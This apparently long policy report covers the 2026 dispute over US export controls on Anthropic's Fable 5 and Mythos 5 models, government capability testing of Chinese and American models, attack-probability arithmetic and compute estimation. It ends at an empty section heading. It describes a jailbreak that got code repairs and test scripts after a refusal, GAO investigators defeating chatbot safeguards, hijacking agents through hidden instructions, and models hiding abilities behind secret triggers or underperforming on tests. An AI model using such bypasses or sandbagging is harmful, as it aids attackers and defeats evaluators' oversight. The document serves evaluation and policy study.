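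At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning to raise concerns, according to Axios, which did not name them. Anthropic understood, however, that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second claim, from an independent security researcher. If the other companies were only passing on Amazon's finding or sharing a general worry about Mythos, their calls gave officials almost no new evidence.

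### Friday 12 June

After Jassy's warning, White House officials met to discuss a response, and security researchers began testing Amazon's claims, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*. Accounts of the next few hours differ sharply. In the table, the officials' version comes from Axios, Politico and a post by Sacks. Anthropic's version comes from its public statement and from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios and Fortune.

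| Time (Eastern) | Officials' version | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Officials talk to the company for hours and ask it to pull the model | The government has not told the company of any national security threat |
| 1 p.m. | They ask Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (no time given) | A caller gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat |
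| Afternoon | Amodei refuses, and Bessent tells him he is making a bad decision | Amodei and colleagues argue that the bypass is narrow, but do not refuse to resolve the issue |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department sends its order as a last resort | The letter arrives without specific details of the concern |
| About 10 p.m. | | Both models are offline |

More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, so both sides could be right that the talks lasted hours. Their accounts of the morning contradict each other. An official told Axios that the conversations took place "early Friday", while Anthropic's source said the ultimatum came without warning. Neither side has published phone records, which would presumably settle this.

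Amodei's part in the decision is also in dispute. Sacks said the order resulted from Amodei's refusal, but an Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei and other executives spoke to officials only after the government had said it would impose the controls.

The accounts of what Anthropic knew are easier to reconcile. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and Anthropic's executives argued about that finding during Friday's calls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. So Anthropic probably knew by that afternoon which jailbreak worried officials, but had to guess whether they had anything else.

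The alleged refusal may partly be a misunderstanding. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". Anthropic did argue that the finding was minor. Officials with a deadline could easily take that as a refusal to act, especially if they already thought the company was careless.

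### The Commerce Department's letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. News Times (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's copy of the letter, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. In Reuters's copy, Lutnick did cite a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not explain what made this likely.

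The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A senior White House official told the Wall Street Journal that President Trump had approved the order despite reservations about hindering innovation.

News reports about China added to the confusion. Albergotti reported on 13 June, from one source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Nolan, retelling the story the next day, wrote that the group had used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. These are different claims, because better safeguards on Fable 5 would not affect a group that already had Mythos. The Post's later story suggests that the group was the Korean company to which Anthropic had given access. Anthropic said that the White House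 did not mention Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. It was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security. Those sales send chips out of the country, whereas someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

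The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on many of the first model's answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the department has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. It also notes that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his order covered nearly all foreigners. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

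### What Amazon had found

Katie Moussouris gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She founded the security company and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion.

The researchers gave Fable 5 software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked it outright to review the code for security problems, it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing whether the flaws had been repaired.

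Officials said that this bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. They reasoned that if American researchers could get around the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

This argument doesn't depend on how serious Amazon's examples were. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, and Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with safeguards added. A method that gets past those safeguards on an easy task may also work on a harder one.

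Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said that government testers, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The company had never promised that narrow jailbreaks were impossible. It planned to limit their scope, watch for them and shut down attacks, and it kept customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose.

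Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards at all. She argued that defenders need a model to repair flaws and test the repairs, so Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She makes a strong case for that trade-off, but defensive work can still help an attacker. A script that checks whether a flaw has been fixed may also show which systems still have it, and attackers can ask for the same repairs as defenders.

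By 16 June, more than 125 other security experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said other models could reproduce the results in the jailbreak reports, and named GPT-5.5, two other Claude models and China's Kimi 2.7.

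The number of signatures is weak evidence about Amazon's paper, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The signatories were better able to judge what other models could do, since many used those models for security work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the same claim about other models, but anyone with the paper could easily check it by giving the same code to GPT-5.5.

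Even if the claim is true, it means only that Amazon's examples added little to what attackers already had, which is less than Anthropic suggested. Fable 5 might still add more if the same method worked on harder tasks. To find out, officials needed someone to try the method on well-defended software with unknown flaws, and then run the same tasks on other models. Anthropic would be right that the bypass was minor if the method worked only on simple repairs, but the government's alarm would be justified, however trivial the original examples were, if the method produced attacks that no other public model could.

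### Which questions officials had answered

Officials knew most about what the model could do. Intelligence agencies had seen Mythos find flaws in their own systems, which is stronger evidence than any call from another company. Some uncertainty remained because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and the tests may have used the earlier Mythos model. But officials had good reason to think Fable 5 would be a powerful hacking tool without its safeguards.

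They knew much less about whether the safeguards would hold. One bypass had been demonstrated, but testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. Together, these findings suggest that the safeguards were strong but imperfect. The key question for the order was whether the bypass would work on more dangerous requests, and nobody had publicly answered it.

The government's case was weakest on Fable 5's marginal risk. The official who said other models fell below Mythos was comparing their overall abilities, not what an attacker could get from each with the safeguards on. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model, and whether his department had tested all models against the same standard. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude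 Mythos 5* (2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order.

Officials knew that the public could use Fable 5, that selected organisations could use Mythos 5, and that Anthropic could switch off both because it had not published the weights. They were also suspicious of one Korean company, which had already lost its access. These facts could justify closer checks on who was using Mythos, but they did not show whether an adversary was using Amazon's method on Fable 5. Anthropic was keeping usage logs to investigate jailbreaks, and these might have helped officials find out.

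It is unclear what the government tested between Thursday and Friday evening. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers began to check Amazon's claims, but did not report what they found or whether they finished. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one.

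Kessler may well be right that the government had assessed Mythos-class models before Jassy called, which would explain how it could act so fast. But an assessment of what the models could do would not show that Amazon's bypass gave people access to those abilities, and Commerce has not published any test showing that it did.

Officials could still have had grounds to pause public access to Fable 5 briefly while testers repeated Amazon's work, because a serious cyberattack can happen within hours and the public already had the model. Those grounds were weaker for withdrawing Mythos 5 from the organisations that were using it to repair their own software, although officials sometimes described the finding as a jailbreak of Mythos too.

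An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another source said the order would never have come if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem. If Anthropic turned down a few days' pause, it made a serious mistake. But Anthropic says it received a demand to take down both models within 90 minutes, with no written evidence.

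Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". The official who spoke to Axios on Friday said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing Fable 5. After about two and a half weeks of negotiations, Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

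## Testing a model without its developer's help

During the dispute over Fable 5, US officials could call Anthropic. They can expect much less cooperation from a Chinese developer, and a company in any country may refuse to talk. Government testers then have to work with whatever the company has released. If it has published the model's weights, they can run the model on their own machines and study or modify it almost however they like. If it offers only a website or an API (a way for other software to send the model requests), they have to test it as customers.

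### Running a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes each step of a test that relied only on what the developer had published. It is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and installed them on its own cloud servers. It never queried Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not read the test questions or change the model partway through. CAISI used a copy that stores each weight less precisely to save memory, because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its customers. A badly configured model can look much weaker than it is, so CAISI reran two of the tests that Z.ai had reported and reproduced the scores. The matching scores also reassured the testers about using the less precise copy.

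To get the model's best performance, CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended. For longer tasks, it added standard agent software, which lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. Z.ai had published a short prompt with instructions for formatting answers, and the model's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without it.

One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch that repairs the flaw. It must build the most powerful attack it can. Testers score how far the attack gets, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. The test covers 41 flaws, and CAISI allowed up to 300 messages for each.

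CAISI gave the same tasks to other models for comparison. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 earned 38%.

To combine many tests into one number, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together from the full set of results:

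chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a scale that compares a model's ability with a task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time, and every additional 200 points of ability triple its odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

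The gap between the two models varied a lot by test, which the single number doesn't show. Both scored 96% or more on competition mathematics. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Testers who hold the weights can go further than CAISI did. They can retrain the model on hacking tasks, remove its refusals, or run it thousands of times without having their account suspended. CAISI left the refusals in place. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. Anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

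Evaluators who have only the weights don't get the training data and can't see who is using the model or for what. They also can't tell from the weights how Z.ai's own service behaves, since the company may add filters there. CAISI warned that tests run through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

### What the tests of Chinese models found

CAISI published the first of these evaluations in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

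The gap in security was much wider. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agent hijacking was also 12 times as likely to succeed against it. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in, say, an email to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Hijacking matters most to governments that want to use the model themselves. This concern applies to EU agencies, which were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure in October 2026, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

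In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it scored 40% on a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, the same as the best DeepSeek model, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its Chinese answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and its English answers only 7%, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

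The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how much a model's results can depend on who picks the tests. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. By CAISI's, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well. Two of the nine tests were private or partly private, which matters because a developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and so raise its score without making it more capable.

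GLM-5.2 did better than the DeepSeek models that CAISI had tested the year before. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, so DeepSeek's weakness to such attacks was evidently not common to all Chinese models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's own test of GLM-5.2, in which the model had five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst to ones that need a decade of experience. Like the other institute, AISI found the model comparable to Opus 4.6, which is useful corroboration because the two used different tests.

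In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes reported their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
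|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Attacks that ran any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7, for the two best |

The network attack uses a simulation called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 finished it at least once despite having no full success on ExploitBench, but the simulated company is poorly defended. Nobody watches for intruders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

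The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. CAISI's stated margin of error was 0.9 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The two teams more likely set up the test slightly differently. Officials shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a gap of two or three points between models in separate reports.

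### Can a trade rival run a fair test?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and administers export controls. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. When it published the first one, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

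Eric Hartford responded with an essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, in which he accused NIST, CAISI's parent agency, of turning open science into a security scare. Using the government's own report for his facts, he pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. He labelled his conclusions about the government's motives as opinion. His factual point is a good one, because a model that is easy to jailbreak is a different problem from a model that spies on its users, and people who heard only Lutnick's statement could easily confuse the two.

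The design of the tests can also favour one side, even when the results are reported honestly. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models when comparing them with Kimi K3. The institutes therefore did not compare Kimi K3 with the products that people can buy.

CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards when it measured GLM-5.2's capabilities, then switched them back on to measure resistance to misuse. Each choice makes sense for what it was measuring. But a reader who combined the two results would picture an American product with both its full hacking ability and all its filters, which no customer can get.

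CAISI's defenders can reply that it publishes enough for others to check its work. It lists its budgets, settings and software, and many of its tests are public. Anybody with enough computing power can download the Chinese models and repeat the tests. Some of its findings also favor Chinese models, which would not help a government that wanted to disparage them. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

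This reply is fairly convincing about the size of the capability gap. AISI's separate tests found a similar gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, did too, using Epoch's own index. AISI works with CAISI, so it is not a fully independent check, but it ran its own tasks.

Other parts of the work are harder to check. Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private tests, and publishing the questions would let developers train on them. Outsiders also cannot obtain versions of the American models without safeguards. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the group of top American models behind the 76% figure in the Kimi K3 assessment, so outsiders don't know which models to test.

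The reply also depends on CAISI continuing to publish. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a June order to stop publishing, though the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results still came out in July.

The measured gap is therefore probably real. Officials in other countries have more reason to be suspicious of which risks CAISI chose to measure, and of how a minister describes the results, than of the gap itself.

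### Testing as a customer

When a model's weights are secret, testers open accounts and send it prompts. They should record the date, the exact version of the model and every response, because the company can replace the model at any time. They should also repeat each prompt, since the same prompt can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested the four most used chatbots in spring 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts helped choose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario, and its investigators then tried to get a workable plan from the chatbot.

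Investigators obtained information that could help an attacker from all four chatbots, in under 12 hours each. In every case their requests triggered safeguards, such as a refusal or a suspended account, which the investigators got around with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO withheld sensitive details and did not disclose which chatbot produced which result.

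Testing covertly was a strength because a company that knows it is dealing with government testers might treat their accounts differently, whereas GAO met the same obstacles as any other user. But GAO ran the experiment only once with each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One success in one attempt shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often, since even a true success rate of 5% would produce that result one time in 20. The results also can't be used to rank the four companies, because GAO didn't test all their chatbots with the same scenario.

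GAO's most important finding on marginal risk was that the chatbots assembled existing information into a plan within hours, when the work might otherwise take weeks or months. An uplift study could measure how much of that time a typical attacker would save.

GAO released its report on 18 November, about seven months after the tests. By then, all four companies had told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards. That may well be true, but nobody can now test the April versions as the public used them. A model downloaded to a government server avoids this problem because the copy doesn't change.

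Testers who work as customers cannot tell whether a model that refuses a request could have carried it out, and they also send every question through the company's servers. A ministry that tests a foreign chatbot on its worst fears about its own power grid therefore reveals those fears to a foreign company.

### Why a low score may be too low

Test results usually understate what a model could do for a determined attacker. AISI wrote that its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were probably slight underestimates, because it had made no special effort to get the best performance from either model. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and a fixed budget, which makes comparisons fair, but attackers can build tools around one model's particular strengths, retrain it on examples of successful attacks, and pay for longer runs.

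AISI noticed a related problem in The Last Ones. When a model gets stuck partway through, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Better note-keeping software might fix the second problem fairly easily.

A model may also underperform when tested, and a developer could train one to hide an ability until it receives a secret trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report warning that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Holding the weights helps, since testers can vary how realistic a task looks and compare the results. They can also retrain the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises much more than such brief training could explain, it probably already had the ability. But testers can't try every possible trigger, so they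 can't completely rule one out.

Sometimes a developer announces that it has reduced an ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot did this in October 2026 for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. If that model scores low on hacking, it may have lost the knowledge or learned not to use it. Attackers can reverse the second change much more easily. Testers can tell the two apart by measuring how much retraining it takes to restore the ability.

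Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model that has seen the test questions in training will score too high, and success in The Last Ones overstates how well a model would do on a defended network. So a test gives a lower bound only on what the model can do under test conditions, and the model could succeed less often against a real hospital or power company.

### How many failures are enough?

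Suppose testers ask a model to break into a system 20 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest rate that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So the model may still succeed in up to about 14% of attempts.

An attacker may get many more attempts than the testers did. If each has a 3% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

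1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The hypothetical contractor's two successes in 60 attempts on hospital software suggest a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, the contractor would have had about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing no successes in 20 attempts.

| Attempts | Highest success rate still possible if all fail | Chance of at least one success at 3% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 46% |
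| 41 | 7% | 71% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.9% |

Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on all 41 flaws, but its success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 7%, if the 41 are a fair sample. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If that rate is 10%, an attacker who tried 30 times would have a 96% chance of finishing at least once.

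Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The calculation holds only if attempts are independent. Suppose a model always succeeds against three systems in every hundred and never against the rest. Its average success rate is 3%, but an attacker who tries one system a hundred times still has only a 3% chance of getting in. If the attacker instead tries a hundred different systems once each, they can expect to enter about three. The 95% figure is therefore too high for an attacker with one particular target, but about right for one who will accept any target. Repeated attempts are also harder in practice, because a failed attack may alert the defenders.

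Officials can use this arithmetic to decide how much testing to ask for. If a single success would do serious damage and attackers can retry freely, 20 failures are too few to be reassuring. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures. If each attempt needs a laboratory and a week of work, as some tests of biological help might, 300 attempts are impractical, and officials will have to compensate with better elicitation and expert judgment on the few attempts they can make.

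### What the developer could add

A developer could shorten much of this work. For a closed model, the most useful thing it can provide is a version without the safeguards, which governments usually get through agreements on testing before release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results for the two OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards disabled. Both broke into a simulated network that had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI might have recorded only refusals if it had tested the public versions.

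Only the developer can say for certain what was in the training data, and therefore whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers. Outsiders would have to run experiments to learn how Moonshot's engineers restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the engineers already know. Developers may also have tried thousands of prompts and tools on a model, so they can tell testers which work best. They can also supply earlier versions for comparison.

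Testers have reason to check what a company gives them, because it could hand over a weakened version of its model or recommend poor tools. If the model is open-weight, they can compare the company's advice with their own results, as CAISI did with Z.ai's mathematics prompt. They cannot check a closed model's usage logs this way, because only the developer has them.

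## Estimating a system that cannot be tested

Government testers can open an account with a foreign developer and see how its model answers, but some models are not available to them. A developer may keep its strongest model for its own staff or sell it only at home, or a government may forbid it to serve foreigners, as the US Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 in June 2026. Officials must then rely on indirect evidence. They can estimate how much computing power went into the model, read what its developer publishes, watch what the company buys and whom it hires, ask their intelligence services, or extrapolate from earlier models.

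### Counting chips

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and an outsider can try to estimate how much:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run actually achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose that a foreign company has 50,000 chips, that each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the company trains a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

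50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

This is above 10²⁶, the threshold that AI laws in California and New York use to define a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But an outsider will rarely know any of the inputs exactly, and modest errors multiply:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
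| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Operations | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is about nine times the low one, which falls below the threshold. An analyst is unlikely to make all three errors in the same direction, but could also make a mistake that this range doesn't cover. For example, the company may have been using half its chips to serve customers.

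The number of chips is often the hardest input to check. Barnett notes that counting is easier because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and states are unlikely to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. A developer might also learn to spread one training run over several smaller sites. Internet providers could look for the unusual data traffic between these sites, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

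Outsiders have made large errors in estimating the computing power behind even a well-known American company's models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people generally overestimate the figure for its models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, the models that worried governments most, to have used more.

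### Why a good count still says little about capability

Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one score, along with estimates of training compute where it has them. For most recent closed models it gives no compute figure, and it labels several of the figures it does give "speculative". Three models show how loosely compute and capability are connected:

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Capability score |
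|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Training Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations as training Kimi K2.5, and the two models scored about the same. Even if the speculative figure for Grok 4 is five times too high, the difference is still 17-fold. Moonshot, which built Kimi K2.5, had six more months of published research to draw on, which explains part of the difference. But GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4, and OpenAI apparently used about an eighth as much computing power to train it as Grok 4 took.

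Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that this algorithmic progress had been so fast in recent years that it dominated the growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his conclusion that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

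That uncertainty quickly overwhelms any care taken in counting chips. If a model needs 50,000 chips for 90 days now, a developer could later match it in the same time with far fewer:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 16,700 | 5,600 |
| 6-fold | 8,300 | 1,400 |
| 60-fold | 830 | 14 |

An intelligence service might find 5,600 chips, but it has little hope of finding 14. The highest rate may well be wrong, and a rate measured over one period may not continue. But officials can't safely apply the average rate to a particular developer either, because they don't know which unpublished improvements it has made.

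A developer can also save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An analyst who estimated a distilled model's ability from its training compute would probably guess too low.

Chip counts are still useful for other purposes. Kaplan wrote that computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, making training data and reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company's total stock of chips therefore helps indicate how fast it can improve. A country with hardly any chips is unlikely to have trained a frontier model recently, though it could be running a stolen one, which takes only a few chips.

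### Publications, purchases and intelligence

A developer's own papers are the easiest source to obtain, and they may describe a model's size, training methods and test scores. But the developer chooses what to publish, so the papers can overstate the model's ability. Outsiders' first impressions can too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes how, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, admirers in Silicon Valley compared its performance on long, independent tasks to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. About two weeks later, CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old.

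The developer does not select what a leak reveals, but officials can misread leaked information even when it is genuine. Developers long guarded their figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (a lower loss is better). OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December. If a spy had stolen OpenAI's figures earlier, analysts would have seen 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for o3, and would probably have concluded that GPT-4.5 was the stronger model. But o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and GPT-4.5 scores 137, because o3 gained most of its ability from reinforcement learning, which the loss figure leaves out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining,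 but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

Purchases give earlier warning because a company has to order chips, electricity and cooling equipment months before it can train anything with them. These orders show what the company could do, but not whether it will train one large model, run many small experiments or rent the chips out. Hiring can reveal a secret programme, but this signal will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. Outsiders also have trouble measuring that change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs, and proposes that the company report how much of its research AI performs.

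Intelligence services may be able to obtain much better evidence, such as a developer's internal test results or an account from someone who has used the model. If they steal the weights, the government can test the model directly. Anything less needs interpretation, which can be hard even for evaluators working with the developer's permission. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. An agency with a few intercepted documents should expect to be less sure than METR, which could ask the people who wrote the evidence what they meant.

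Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign government that reads the public version therefore sees METR's conclusions about risk but not the main evidence for them.

### Extending the trend

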